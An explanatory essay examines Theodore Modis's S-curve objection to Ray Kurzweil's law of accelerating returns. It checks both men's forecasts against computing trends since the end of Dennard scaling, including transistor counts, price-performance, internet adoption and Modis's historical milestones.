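# The S-curve objection to accelerating returns, tested against computing since the end of Dennard scaling

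## What did Kurzweil claim, and what is an S-curve?

The law of accelerating returns is the American inventor Ray Kurzweil's name for a pattern he finds in the history of technology. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argued that each generation of technology supplies better tools for making the next, so technology's power and cost-effectiveness grow exponentially. Any one method, which he called a paradigm, sustains this growth only until it exhausts its potential, and then a new paradigm takes over and growth continues. Kurzweil also held that a technology attracts more money as it becomes more cost-effective, which makes the rate of growth itself rise exponentially.

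His main example was computing. The essay's dates ran from 2023, when $1,000 would buy the processing power of one human brain, to 2059. The date people now associate with him, 2045, came four years later in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). That is when he expected the Singularity, a period of technological change so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly. The research project AI Impacts reconstructed the calculation in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. Kurzweil estimated that all living human brains together perform about 10^26 computations per second. He expected that in the early 2030s $1,000 would buy 10^17 computations per second and the world would spend about a trillion dollars a year on computing, so one year's new machines would match all those brains. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 alone would buy 10^26, and a year's new machines would have about a billion times the processing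 power of all human brains. The date is therefore an extrapolation of what a dollar of computing buys, combined with a guess at how much computing it would take to upend society.

### Exponential growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor over equal periods of time. Its value is X(t) = X₀ e^(at), where X₀ is the starting value, t is time, e is the constant 2.718… and a is the growth rate. The time it takes to double, called the doubling time, is about 0.69 divided by a. If a is 0.1 per year, the quantity takes 6.9 years to grow from one to two, and also 6.9 years to grow from one billion to two billion.

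Kurzweil explained the effect in 2005 with a lake where the number of lily pads doubles every few days. The owner sees that they cover less than 1 percent of the water and goes on holiday. While he is away they double seven times, a 128-fold increase, and he returns to find the lake covered and his fish dead.

He also claimed something stronger for computing. In the 2001 essay he plotted 49 calculators and computers from the whole twentieth century by the speed that $1,000 bought. The doubling time shrank, from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966, and to one year by the time he wrote. This is double exponential growth: growth whose rate itself grows exponentially. The formula Kurzweil fitted to the century's data gives the calculations per second that $1,000 buys as

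10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11).

The growth is called double exponential because the year is in an exponent inside another exponent. The formula implies a doubling time of about four years in 1900 and about 1.2 years in 2000.

### The logistic curve

Kurzweil's parable ends when the lilies reach the shore. They cannot double again, and in a real lake they would have slowed down well before that, as open water became scarce. The simplest mathematical description of such growth is the logistic curve, or S-curve. Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster who became Kurzweil's most persistent critic on this point, gives the rule behind it in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012): the rate of growth is proportional both to the growth already accomplished and to the growth still remaining. Biologists use it for rabbits in a fenced field, and epidemiologists for the spread of a disease.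 The equation is

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−a(t − t₀))).

X(t) is the size of the quantity at time t, and M is the ceiling, where the curve flattens. The constant a sets the steepness, and early on it is the exponential growth rate. The inflection point, t₀, is the time at which X reaches half of M. Penetration is X divided by M, the share of the ceiling reached so far.

Long before t₀, the 1 in the denominator is negligible next to the other term, so the formula reduces to M e^(a(t − t₀)), an exponential. Every logistic curve therefore resembles a matching exponential early on. The table uses Modis's illustrative values of 100 for the ceiling, 0.1 per year for the steepness and year 50 for the midpoint.

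| Year | Logistic curve | Matching exponential | Exponential ÷ logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 1.80 | 1.83 | 1.02 |
| 20 | 4.74 | 4.98 | 1.05 |
| 30 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 1.14 |
| 40 | 26.9 | 36.8 | 1.37 |
| 50 | 50.0 | 100 | 2.00 |
| 60 | 73.1 | 272 | 3.72 |
| 70 | 88.1 | 739 | 8.39 |

Because the ceiling is 100, the second column is also the penetration in percent. For twenty years the two curves stay within 5 percent of each other, which is less than the error in most historical data on computer prices. Modis considers a gap of 15 percent large enough that nobody could still confuse them, and the curves reach that gap shortly after year 30, when the logistic curve is at 13 percent penetration. At the midpoint the exponential is twice as high as the logistic curve. Twenty years later it is more than eight times as high, and the logistic curve is nearing its ceiling.

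Growth on a logistic curve starts to slow at different times depending on how it is measured. The number of units added per year rises until the inflection point and then falls. The percentage growth rate falls from the start, because it equals a multiplied by the share of the ceiling still unfilled. At 10 percent penetration the rate is a tenth below its original value, and at the midpoint it is half that value. An industry can therefore report record yearly gains even though its percentage growth rate has been falling for decades.

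### Logarithmic scales and the knee that is not there

On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal ratios rather than equal amounts, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Exponential growth appears as a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. Double exponential growth bends upward, and a logistic curve starts out straight and then flattens. On an ordinary chart, all three rise steeply in their early phase and look much the same, so people who argue about long-run growth use logarithmic charts.

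On a logarithmic chart with a range as wide as Kurzweil's, a growth process can be halfway to its limit and still look like a straight line. His fitted formula spans more than fourteen powers of ten between 1900 and 2000. At its midpoint, a logistic curve has half the value of the matching exponential, a gap that takes up only about 2 percent of the chart's height.

Logarithmic charts also show what is wrong with a recurring idea in Kurzweil's 2005 book. He wrote that information technology was reaching the "knee of the curve", the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable, soon to be followed by explosive growth. Such a bend is visible on an ordinary chart, but its position depends on the chart's scale. If the vertical axis covers a range about a thousand times larger, which is ten doublings, the knee appears ten doubling times later. On a logarithmic chart, the same trend is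 a straight line with no knee.

The writer Kevin Kelly points out in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay from his online book The Technium, that exponential growth plotted up to the present, in any century, looks steep at the right-hand edge. If the same curve is extended by ten years, the stretch that had looked vertical becomes part of the flat section, and a new stretch looks vertical at the new edge.

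In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006), Kurzweil agreed that "an exponential looks the same everywhere," but argued that its consequences differ along the curve. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 in three doublings, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later the network grew from 10 million nodes to 80 million, also in three doublings, and the world changed. A knee in this sense is the level at which a technology starts to matter to people, and it can't be found by inspecting the curve. Kurzweil also wrote that his method of extending a straight line on a logarithmic chart requires first making sure that the paradigms needed to continue it are available and will not saturate. He and Modis disagree about whether they are available.

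### Moore's law, transistor density and price-performance

Testing whether computing has slowed requires choosing what to measure. Three quantities are often called Moore's law, but the name correctly applies to only one of them.

Putting more components on a chip makes each one cheaper, until defects ruin too many chips. Gordon Moore, then research director at Fairchild Semiconductor and later a co-founder of Intel, observed in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965) that the number of components per chip that made each one cheapest had roughly doubled every year. It was then about 50, and he forecast 65,000 by 1975. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), he divided the growth since 1959 into three factors. Chips had become about 20 times larger, and finer lines had packed components about 32 times more densely. He attributed the remaining factor of about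 100 to cleverer circuit and device design. Moore judged that such cleverness could add at most another factor of four, so he slowed his forecast to a doubling every two years. The revised forecast became Moore's law: the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

Transistor density is the number of transistors per unit of chip area. It differs from the number of transistors per chip, which a manufacturer can also raise by making a bigger chip. Greater density does not guarantee cheaper transistors. In *Measuring Moore's Law*, the economist Kenneth Flamm (2017) shows that the cost of a transistor equals the cost of processing a unit of silicon area multiplied by the area each transistor occupies. Each new generation of manufacturing used to shrink the smallest printable feature by 30 percent, which roughly halved the area of a transistor (0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5). With processing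 costs roughly constant and a new generation every three years, the cost of a transistor fell by about 21 percent a year. When generations began to arrive every two years, from the mid-1990s, the implied fall was almost 30 percent a year.

Either term of the identity can depart from its trend without the other. Processing costs stayed level for decades because manufacturers periodically moved to larger silicon wafers, but the next larger wafer, expected around 2012, had not arrived when Flamm wrote. Zvi Or-Bach, a chip executive who promotes three-dimensional designs, argued in 2014 that the cost of a transistor had stopped falling at the 28-nanometre generation. Milind Shah of Google said in 2023 that it had stayed flat since then. Manufacturers kept shrinking transistors anyway, because packing them more closely still made whole systems faster and more efficient.

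Price-performance is the number of computations per second that a fixed sum buys, adjusted for inflation. Kurzweil chose this measure because he expected Moore's law to end by 2019, and because it also captures improvements in design, such as processing several instructions in parallel or keeping data close to the processor. According to the research group Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300, a chip for artificial intelligence, costs about 5.5 times what the company's P100 cost at its launch in 2016, after inflation. It delivers roughly 200 times the performance, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much, a figure that counting transistors would not produce. The result also depends on what one counts as a computation. Kurzweil counted instructions per second for the older machines, while Epoch AI counts each chip's peak operations, weighted by the number of bits in the numbers they work on.

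The three can grow at different rates. If designers get more computation out of the same number of transistors, price-performance rises without any advance in Moore's law. Transistor counts can also keep growing while each transistor runs no faster, or while a seller with little competition keeps the savings as profit. Price-performance is also distinct from the total amount of computing in the world, which grows when people spend more as well. Epoch AI's dashboard *Trends in AI* (2026) shows that performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023, while the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing 2.5-fold a year.

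### The dispute and its test

Modis published his own study of accelerating change in 2002, a year after Kurzweil's essay. In 2005 the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* asked him and four other members of its editorial board to review Kurzweil's book. His review, *The Singularity Myth*, called the book one of the most serious publications on the subject but said it lacked scientific rigour. He has kept up the argument for two decades, and *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counts AI as a milestone comparable to the internet but still finds that the growth of complexity in human affairs is at about its peak.

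Kurzweil and Modis agree on more than their tone suggests. Kurzweil explicitly calls Moore's law an S-curve. In *Making AI Inevitable*, the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) summarise his view as being that individual technologies level off while their succession grows exponentially. Modis accepts that new S-curves replace old ones, but he denies that they can do so indefinitely. In his view, the small curves together trace a larger one, called an envelope curve, which also has a ceiling.

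In 2001 nobody could settle this by looking at computers, because integrated circuits were still improving on every measure. *Modeling Performance of Data Collection Systems for High-Energy Physics* (2024) describes exponential growth until then in both processor density and clock speed, the number of steps a chip performs per second. The two stopped rising together in the mid-2000s, when Dennard scaling broke down. This was the rule that had let engineers shrink transistors without raising the power used per unit of chip area. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) recounts that clock speeds stalled near 4 gigahertz and chipmakers turned to putting several processors on one chip. Transistor counts stayed close to their straight line on a logarithmic scale until 2021, according to the series Our World in Data charts in *Moore's law has accurately predicted the progress in transistor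 counts*.

One source of growth failed while another continued, around the time Kurzweil's book appeared. Both men had published their forecasts before anyone could know what would follow. The two decades since are long enough to distinguish the possibilities. Over twenty years, price-performance grows about a millionfold if it doubles every year and about a thousandfold if it doubles every two years. If it follows a logistic curve and has passed the midpoint, it cannot double again. These differences are large enough to detect despite considerable disagreement about how to measure a computer.

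## What did Theodore Modis argue, and how have his forecasts turned out?

Theodore Modis argued at length against Kurzweil in his 2006 review of *The Singularity Is Near* and in a 2012 chapter. Kurzweil had already granted that growth must stop one day, but Modis tried to calculate how much was left. He gave numbers and dates, and enough of those dates have passed to check his forecasts.

### From the growth law to a sevenfold limit

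In the review, Modis objected that Kurzweil relied on a mathematical function where he needed a law of nature. He argued that nothing in nature grows as a pure exponential, and that anything that seems to is in the early part of a logistic curve. He said this applies even to explosions, which have a beginning, a peak and an end, so their running total traces a very steep S-curve.

Modis also took Kurzweil's double exponential for a product of logistic growth. It appears only when Kurzweil divides by price, as in calculations per second per $1,000, and Modis read it as the ratio of two logistic curves, one for rising processor performance and one for falling processor cost. A careful forecaster would fit each curve separately and then divide. The growth rate of the ratio is the growth rate of performance plus the rate at which cost is falling, so it can rise for a few decades if cost starts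 to drop quickly while performance is still climbing. But this explanation puts a ceiling on performance per dollar only if cost levels off above zero. If cost follows a logistic curve all the way down to zero, it ends up shrinking by a constant percentage a year, and performance per dollar keeps growing exponentially even after performance itself has stopped growing.

His next step was to ask where on the S-curve the world stands. An exponential has no landmarks, but a logistic curve has a midpoint and a ceiling, so a position on it means something. Modis estimated the position from the gap between the curve and its matching exponential. Write u for e^(a(t − t₀)). The exponential is then Mu and the logistic curve is Mu/(1 + u), which makes the penetration p equal to u/(1 + u). The exponential exceeds the logistic curve by a fraction u of the curve's current level, and solving for u gives

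gap = p / (1 − p).

The ceiling is 1/p times today's level.

| Penetration | Gap between the curves | Ceiling ÷ today's level |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 100 |
| 7% | 7.5% | 14.3 |
| 10% | 11.1% | 10 |
| 13% | 14.9% | 7.7 |
| 25% | 33.3% | 4 |
| 50% | 100% | 2 |

The figures in Modis's 2012 chapter match this formula, but he wrongly described the gap as a fraction of the final ceiling. Measured that way, the gap would be only 2 percent at 13 percent penetration, and it would reach 15 percent at about 32 percent penetration, where only a threefold rise remains.

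Modis's threshold for telling an S-curve from an exponential is the point where growth has reached 13 percent of its ceiling. The ceiling is then 7.7 times the current level, which he rounds to "about 7 times."

If a trend still looks exponential, its penetration is below 13 percent, so it has at least a sevenfold rise ahead, but the rise could also be a hundredfold or a millionfold. To set an upper limit, Modis needed a second argument, which he called infant mortality. Rabbits can eat a tree seedling that is below a tenth of its final height, and passers-by can tread on it. Similarly, he argued, no growth process below a tenth of its final size can have a serious impact on society. Kurzweil maintained that his trends had reached the knee, where the impact becomes serious. If so, their penetration must be between 10 and 13 percent, which leaves room for them to grow by a factor of 7 to 10,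 the range Modis gives in a short summary in *There Will Be No Singularity*.

Three historical cases widened the range slightly. Cumulative oil production in the United States looked exponential for about a century. Modis placed its knee in the early 1930s, when cars had replaced almost all horses. The fitted S-curve was then at 7 percent of its ceiling. World population was at 8 percent of its ceiling in the middle of the seventeenth century, when some historians say the population explosion began. For transistors on Intel's processors, he arrived at 12.5 percent. The lowest figure, 7 percent, gives his outer limit, a fourteenfold rise from the knee to the ceiling.

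### What the limit takes for granted

The fourteenfold limit is only as reliable as the ceilings used to calculate it. For Moore's law, Modis took the ceiling from Gordon Moore's expectation of three more generations of chips, not from the data. Three doublings make a factor of eight, which put the level at the time at 12.5 percent of the ceiling. The S-curve that Modis drew through the Intel data flattens by the late 2020s because he constrained it to, yet he treated the flattening as a property of natural growth.

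In 2006, Modis had used the same three processes but placed their knees anywhere from 3 to 28 percent of the ceiling. He put the knee for oil at 10 percent, and the one for population at either 8 percent or, if the population explosion began around 1950, 28 percent. From this he concluded that less than a thirtyfold rise remained, though he allowed a factor of 100 to be generous. By 2012 he had lowered the outer limit to a factor of 14, mostly because he chose different points on the curves as the knees.

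A seedling is a good example of S-curve growth because everyone has seen full-grown trees. Rabbits in a fenced field are another, since the fence and the grass limit how many can live there. A technology's limit is harder to predict, because there are no earlier specimens to compare it with and the people who work on it spend much of their time trying to raise that limit.

Modis fitted one logistic curve to world population from 1900 to 2009 and found a ceiling of about 9 billion. A second curve, fitted to the two millennia since the time of Christ, gave a ceiling of 1.75 trillion, reached around the year 2700. The 6 billion people alive in 2000 were about a third of one percent of that higher ceiling. (Modis gives the penetration as 23 percent, which doesn't follow from his ceiling.) Humanity had surely made a serious impact by then, so the infant-mortality rule fails on this curve by a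 factor of about thirty. Modis called such distant forecasts more fitting for fiction, but he did not dismiss the number. The physicist Cesare Marchetti had calculated that the Earth could support a trillion people, and Modis thought a new S-curve might one day follow the present one.

Intel's chips offer a simple check on the rule. Intel's 1993 Pentium had 3.1 million transistors, and by then offices around the world depended on microprocessors. A fourteenfold limit would have capped Intel's chips at about 43 million transistors, roughly the number in the Pentium 4 of 2000. By 2012 Intel was selling a processor with a thousand times as many transistors as the Pentium.

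Modis also applied his limit to supercomputers. In 2006 he read off Kurzweil's chart that they would reach about 6 × 10^23 operations per second in 2045, allowed for some further growth, and put the final ceiling below 10^25. Kurzweil's ultimate figure was 10^50. In the 2012 chapter, Modis gives a different main reason for the shortfall. He argues that people will stop wanting more computing power, just as they no longer demand faster cars or thinner pocket calculators. That may still happen, but Epoch AI finds that sales of AI computing power are growing fast.

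### Small S-curves inside a large one

None of this addresses Kurzweil's main point, that a new technology takes over when an old one levels off. Modis's answer, based on work he had published in 1994, was that sustained growth comes in S-shaped steps. Some fundamental change, such as a mutation or a major invention, opens a niche, growth fills it, and the next step starts where the last one ended. The steps become larger and longer as their envelope curve approaches its midpoint, and smaller and shorter after that.

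Modis gave two examples of waves that add up to one large S-curve. Chemists discovered the stable elements in four regularly spaced waves over three centuries, and Italy built its railways in three waves.

Both examples also involve things that could run out, since there are only so many stable elements and Italy has only so much land for track. Whether a sequence without such a limit flattens depends on the size of its steps. If every new technology multiplies performance by the same factor in the same time, the steps trace an exponential, but if the factor shrinks towards one, they trace an S-curve. The logistic law describes growth within a step, not the size of the next step. Modis drew an envelope whose steps shrink, but the drawing doesn't prove that computing has such an envelope.

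The scheme has two testable consequences. First, growth should pause between steps. Modis expected each pause to last about as long as the rapid growth before it, which meant about twenty years for microchips and operating systems. Second, the scheme gives a rule for judging saturation from the length of product life cycles.

| Life cycle, relative to the longest | Saturation while cycles lengthen | Saturation while cycles shorten |
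|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.70 | 31% | 69% |
| 0.41 | 20% | 80% |
| 0.30 | 13% | 87% |
| 0.17 | 3% | 97% |

Modis imagined a labourer loading boxes at a computer maker's dock. In his example, if the labourer notices that the names on the boxes change three times as often as they used to, the technology is about 87 percent exhausted.

Modis tried the rule on Microsoft Windows. Windows XP had lasted longest before its successor appeared. Vista lasted 57 percent as long, and Windows 7 would last 53 percent as long if Windows 8 came out in 2012, as it did. Modis concluded that Windows technology would then be between 69 and 80 percent exhausted and would reach its end by the late 2020s. Microsoft went on to release Windows 10 in July 2015 and didn't replace it until October 2021, so it lasted a year longer than XP. The rule treats the longest life cycle as the midpoint, so it would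 now put Windows at 50 percent exhausted around 2018, well below the 69 to 80 percent Modis had calculated for 2012. The result changed because Microsoft had decided to update Windows 10 continuously instead of replacing it, so product names are a poor measure of how much a technology has left.

### Transistors, internet users and the American economy

Modis had some reason to trust his method. Using data up to 1988, he had fitted a logistic curve to AIDS deaths as a share of all deaths in the United States. The curve had a ceiling of 2.3 percent, at a time when other forecasts were catastrophic. The data for the following years stayed close to the curve, and the share stopped growing around 1995. His forecasts about technology and the economy have been much less accurate.

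Modis's most relevant forecast was that the number of transistors per microprocessor would level off by the late 2020s at less than eight times its 2012 value. Intel's largest processor in 2012, Poulson, had about 3.1 billion transistors, which puts the ceiling at about 25 billion.

Modis based his curve on Intel's chips, so they are the fairest place to start. Intel's top Xeon 6+ server processor, the 6990E+, has 288 cores and 576 megabytes of level-3 cache (fast memory inside the processor), according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel Xeon 6+ ‘Clearwater Forest’ puts 18A in the data center*. A standard cache cell takes six transistors per bit, so the cache alone needs about 29 billion, which exceeds the limit he forecast even without the cores. However, Intel assembles the processor from 29 chiplets, separate pieces of silicon in one package, according to heise online's *Server CPU*. Someone who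 counts only the transistors on one chiplet could still defend the forecast for Intel.

Nvidia's products make that defence harder to sustain. The graphics processor in its RTX 5090, a gaming card from 2025, has 92 billion transistors. Its manufacturing process allows a little over 100 billion on one die (a single piece of silicon), according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's new six trillion transistor Vera Rubin superchip for AI*. The company's newest accelerator, Rubin, has 336 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026), and Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* describes it as a two-die design. Nvidia's general-purpose processor, Vera, has 227 billion, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA To Dominate The AI Markets With Its Rubin Platform*.

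| Product | Transistors, billions | Multiple of Poulson |
|---|---|---|
| Intel Poulson, 2012 | 3.1 | 1 |
| Modis's ceiling for the late 2020s | under 25 | under 8 |
| Intel Xeon 6990E+, 29 chiplets | over 29 | over 9 |
| Nvidia RTX 5090, one die | 92 | 30 |
| Nvidia Vera processor | 227 | 73 |
| Nvidia Rubin accelerator, two dies | 336 | 108 |

Comparing Nvidia's accelerators with an Intel server chip overstates the growth, since graphics chips were already larger in 2012. Nvidia's largest that year had 7.1 billion transistors. The RTX 5090's die has 13 times as many, each Rubin die about 24 times as many, and the Rubin package 47 times as many. All three multiples are above eight but well below the roughly hundredfold growth that doubling every two years would have produced between late 2012 and early 2026. Transistors per die have doubled about every 2.9 years and transistors per package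 about every 2.4. Growth has therefore slowed, but only mildly and without the ceiling Modis described. Counts could still flatten by the end of the decade, as he expected, but at a far higher level.

Modis's forecast for the internet failed outright. He announced the end of the "Internet rush" in 2005 and repeated the claim in 2012. He said the share of people online had reached its ceiling of 72 percent in the United States and would not rise much above 67 percent in the European Union. In the rest of the world, he expected it to grow from 18 percent to 33 percent in ten years, then stall for about a decade while Africa, China and India built the infrastructure to add many more users.

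The lull Modis forecast did not happen. By 2024 about two thirds of the world's population was online. The United States and the European Union have about a tenth of the world's people, so even if everyone there was online, the share elsewhere was above 60 percent, nearly double the forecast. In the United States and the European Union, it was above 90 percent. Growth continued largely because smartphones let people go online without a computer or a fixed line. Modis had estimated the ceiling for one way of using the internet and treated it as the limit for all internet use.

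Modis had better statistical grounds for his forecast of American economic output. He showed that a logistic curve fitted inflation-adjusted GDP about three times better than an exponential one by the chi-square test, a standard measure of how far data stray from a curve. He was also right that growth had slowed since the post-war decades and that Kurzweil's thick straight line hid the slowdown. The logistic curve's midpoint fell in 2013, and Modis wrote that growth would progressively slow from then on. After the midpoint of a logistic curve, even the number of dollars added each year declines. Instead, the yearly gains in dollars became larger, and growth averaged about 2.5 percent a year from 2013 to 2024, compared with about 1.8 percent in the twelve years before. The earlier period includes the financial crisis, which makes recent growth look stronger by comparison.

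### Milestones and the arrival of AI

Modis's most ambitious forecast concerns history as a whole. For his 2002 study, he collected lists of turning points, from the Big Bang to the internet, and grouped 302 events into 28 clusters, which he called canonical milestones. Kurzweil then used the data in the opening charts of *The Singularity Is Near* as evidence that change is speeding up.

To turn dates into a measure of change, Modis defined a milestone's importance as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next milestone. If all the milestones are about equally important, the change each one brings is inversely proportional to the interval that follows. He then fitted an exponential and a bell-shaped curve to these values. The bell is the growth rate of a logistic curve, so it peaks at the logistic's inflection point. Both curves fitted the past about equally well, and Modis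 called the bell's slight advantage a weak argument, but their forecasts differ greatly. The last column of the table comes from his 2025 paper, in which AI is the latest milestone.

| Coming milestone | Exponential fit, after the internet | Bell-shaped fit, after the internet | Bell-shaped fit, after AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2009 | 2033 | 2052 |
| Second | 2015 | 2078 | 2092 |
| Third | 2018 | 2146 | 2163 |
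| Fourth | 2020 | 2270 | 2310 |
| Fifth | 2021 | 2515 | 2634 |

Under the exponential fit, milestones as important as the internet would have been arriving every six days by 2022. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2024; first published in 2022) noted that five milestones were due by then and none had arrived. He saw no reason to change his dates of 2033 and 2078.

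In the 2025 paper, Modis counts AI as a milestone comparable to the internet and dates it to 2023, 28 years after his 1995 date for the internet. The exponential fit had predicted a gap of 14 years and the bell-shaped fit 38, so AI arrived 14 years later than the first predicted and 10 years earlier than the second. In his 2006 review, Modis had given only a range, 13.4 to 38 years. The actual gap falls within it, but a range that wide was likely to include the right answer.

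The exponential did worse, since it also required four more milestones that Modis doesn't find. But the early arrival was a problem for the bell curve too. The shorter interval after the internet meant that the internet had brought more change than Modis had calculated, so he had to move the peak. In 2002 he had placed it at the internet, with a decline to follow. In the 2025 fit, the internet comes just before the peak and AI is slightly higher. Modis describes the two results as largely compatible, and the curve has kept its width. But its peak is now about 25 years later and once again in the present, so Kevin Kelly's complaint in The Technium that Kurzweil's explosion always seems to be happening now applies to Modis's peak as well.

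Everything else in Modis's method derives from the intervals between milestones. In the 2025 list, the gaps from the Renaissance onward are about 311, 127, 55, 44 and 28 years. A pure exponential would shrink each gap by the same proportion. The first two reductions were nearly 60 percent, and the latest two were 20 and 36 percent, so the compression has eased since the early twentieth century. This supports Modis. But the decline he forecasts requires the gaps to lengthen, and so far each is still shorter than the one before it.

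All of this depends on what counts as a milestone, and Modis has been open about how he chose. In the review, he disclosed that one of his original lists had no dates, so he supplied them himself. Another consisted of his own guesses, and a third was a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online. Kurzweil added the average of the earlier lists as another list and claimed fifteen independent sources. For the 2025 paper, Modis wrote to more than a hundred Nobel laureates. He ended up with 128 events from four lists, including one he made with a colleague and one from ChatGPT, plus a few suggestions from two laureates and two other scientists. His error bars cover the spread of dates within each cluster but not any bias in the choice of events. The fit has three adjustable constants, and by his account the six most recent milestones largely determine it.

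In an afterthought to the 2012 chapter, Modis conceded that people remember recent events better than distant ones, and that this alone could produce the apparent acceleration. An acquaintance had told him that Facebook belonged on his list of milestones because it was as important as the internet, and Modis wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed. In 2025, he reprinted the passage and replied that people remember events of the very highest importance, and that his forecasts rest mainly on the centuries since the Renaissance, too short a time to forget one. His reply addresses forgetting but not the temptation to overrate what is new. His fourteenth milestone is now "Artificial intelligence, big data, social media". If he had accepted Facebook when his acquaintance suggested it, the exponential fit's forecast for 2009 would have been nearly right.

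Modis's forecast was also vague about what the next milestone would be. In 2006 he thought many scientists would accept the biochemist Paul Boyer's candidate, the devastation of species and the environment by human activities. By 2022 he suggested that the milestone for 2033 would be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering, along with a crewed mission to Mars.

Modis explains why change should peak with an analogy to stirring cream into coffee. Disorder rises until the two have mixed completely, but complexity, meaning how hard the mixture is to describe, is greatest halfway through, when the cream forms swirls, and low again at the end. He expects human society to follow the same course. However, the result holds for a closed system, whereas the Earth takes in energy from the Sun. The analogy also doesn't indicate when the peak should come, so he has only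 the milestones to date it.

Modis (2026) is more guarded in his latest paper, *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*. He calls the milestone method a heuristic and leaves open whether the acceleration will continue, level off or reverse. He still expects the next cluster around 2050, probably some combination of bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing, but expects it to add less complexity than AI. If something comparable to AI arrives in the 2030s instead, the gap will have shrunk again, and he will have to move the peak a second time.

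## How did Kurzweil reply, and what would refute him?

Kurzweil answered the S-curve objection in his 2001 essay, before Modis raised it against him. In this many-paradigms reply, he argues that computing keeps growing because engineers switch to a new technology whenever an old one levels off.

### Five paradigms and a predicted sixth

The 49 machines on Kurzweil's chart belong to five paradigms, and he gave an example of each.

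| Paradigm | Kurzweil's example |
|---|---|
| Electromechanical calculators | Machines for the 1890 US census |
| Relays (electrically operated switches) | Robinson, a British codebreaking machine of the Second World War |
| Vacuum tubes | The computer CBS used to predict Eisenhower's election |
| Discrete transistors, each a separate part | Computers for the first space launches |
| Integrated circuits | The personal computer on which he dictated the essay |

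Moore's law describes only the fifth of Kurzweil's computing paradigms. Price-performance had been improving for half a century before anyone made an integrated circuit, so the trend can't have depended on shrinking transistors. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil added that magnetic disks had also improved exponentially, although different engineers at different companies were working on a different physical problem.

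A trend that has survived four changes of technology may well survive a fifth, though four is a small number. Kurzweil also chose his machines because they were famous, which could have skewed the trend. But the roboticist Hans Moravec drew a similar chart from a different but overlapping set of computers, and his trend also steepened over time, so Kurzweil's selection is less likely to explain the pattern.

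Kurzweil also described how one paradigm gives way to the next. As a technology matures, companies put research money into alternatives, and by the time it nears its limit, a successor is usually already in use in some niche. *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)* (Kurzweil, 2004) gives the vacuum tube as an example. In the 1950s engineers kept shrinking tubes to get more computing for the money, until they couldn't make them smaller and keep the vacuum. By then, around 1960, transistors had a strong market in portable radios, and computer makers adopted them.

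According to the 2005 book, each new S-curve is faster and higher than the one before. Kurzweil's own dates contradict the claim that each is faster. He dated integrated circuits to around 1958 and expected Moore's law to end by 2019, which gives the fifth paradigm about sixty years, whereas discrete transistors had dominated computing for roughly a decade. The claim that each curve is higher fits better, since about eight of the fourteen powers of ten in his fitted formula came after 1960.

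In the essay, Kurzweil named three-dimensional circuits as the sixth paradigm. Chips were flat, while the brain gets its power from slow connections working in parallel in three dimensions, and he thought it obvious that computers would go the same way. He listed carbon nanotubes, three-dimensional silicon chips, and optical, crystalline, DNA and quantum computing as candidates. In the book, he narrowed the forecast to three-dimensional molecular computing but was less definite about when Moore's law would end. One chapter puts the end before 2020, and another puts it within two decades. He noted that the earliest estimates had been for 2002 and that Intel was now saying 2022.

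### Why technology is not like rabbits

Critics of exponential forecasts often cite the rabbits of Australia, which multiplied until they ran short of food and space. Kurzweil accepted the example but argued that technology grows differently. Rabbits produce more of the same rabbit, and each new one eats grass that the others need, whereas each generation of technology supplies tools for making a better one. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, but by 2005 they were using computers to work out many details of new ones.

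Kurzweil named a second resource, the "chaos" of the environment, by which he meant a supply of new possibilities to choose from. In biology these come from mutations and changing conditions, and in technology from human ingenuity and changing markets. He called both resources "relatively unbounded."

Both are sources of ideas, but a chip factory also needs money and electricity, which are more like the rabbits' grass. Better tools may also fail to keep growth steady if each improvement is harder to find than the last.

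The book discusses physical limits under the heading "The Criticism from Malthus," after the economist who argued that population tends to outgrow its food supply. Kurzweil says information technology will hit a limit, as rabbit populations do, but only after the transformations he forecasts, because computing a bit takes very little matter and energy. He estimated that an ideally organised one-kilogram computer could perform 10^42 calculations per second, or up to 10^50 if it ran hot, and that the matter and energy of the solar system could support at least 10^70.

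He was less consistent about when these limits would start to matter. In 2001 he wrote that computing would not approach them this century, and in 2005 that it would do so late in the century. His formula supports the second date. If it held that long, $1,000 would buy 10^42 calculations per second in about 2078 and 10^50 by about 2090. Acceleration brings the limits closer, since if growth stayed at the rate the formula gives for 2000, $1,000 would not buy 10^42 calculations per second until about 2130.

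In his 2012 chapter, Modis read this passage as Kurzweil admitting that the exponentials will turn into S-curves but dismissing this as too distant to matter, which is a fair summary. Modis also wrote that Kurzweil seemed unaware that a cascade of S-curves has an envelope that also saturates. This is unfair, because Kurzweil had written that the growth of computation would end once civilisation had saturated the matter and energy within its reach, which amounts to an envelope curve with a very high ceiling.

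Modis and Kurzweil agree that the sequence of paradigms must level off but disagree about when. Modis tried to infer the ceiling from the shape of past growth, which has the problems already described. Kurzweil took his ceiling from physics, but physics gives only an upper bound, so computing could level off far below 10^42.

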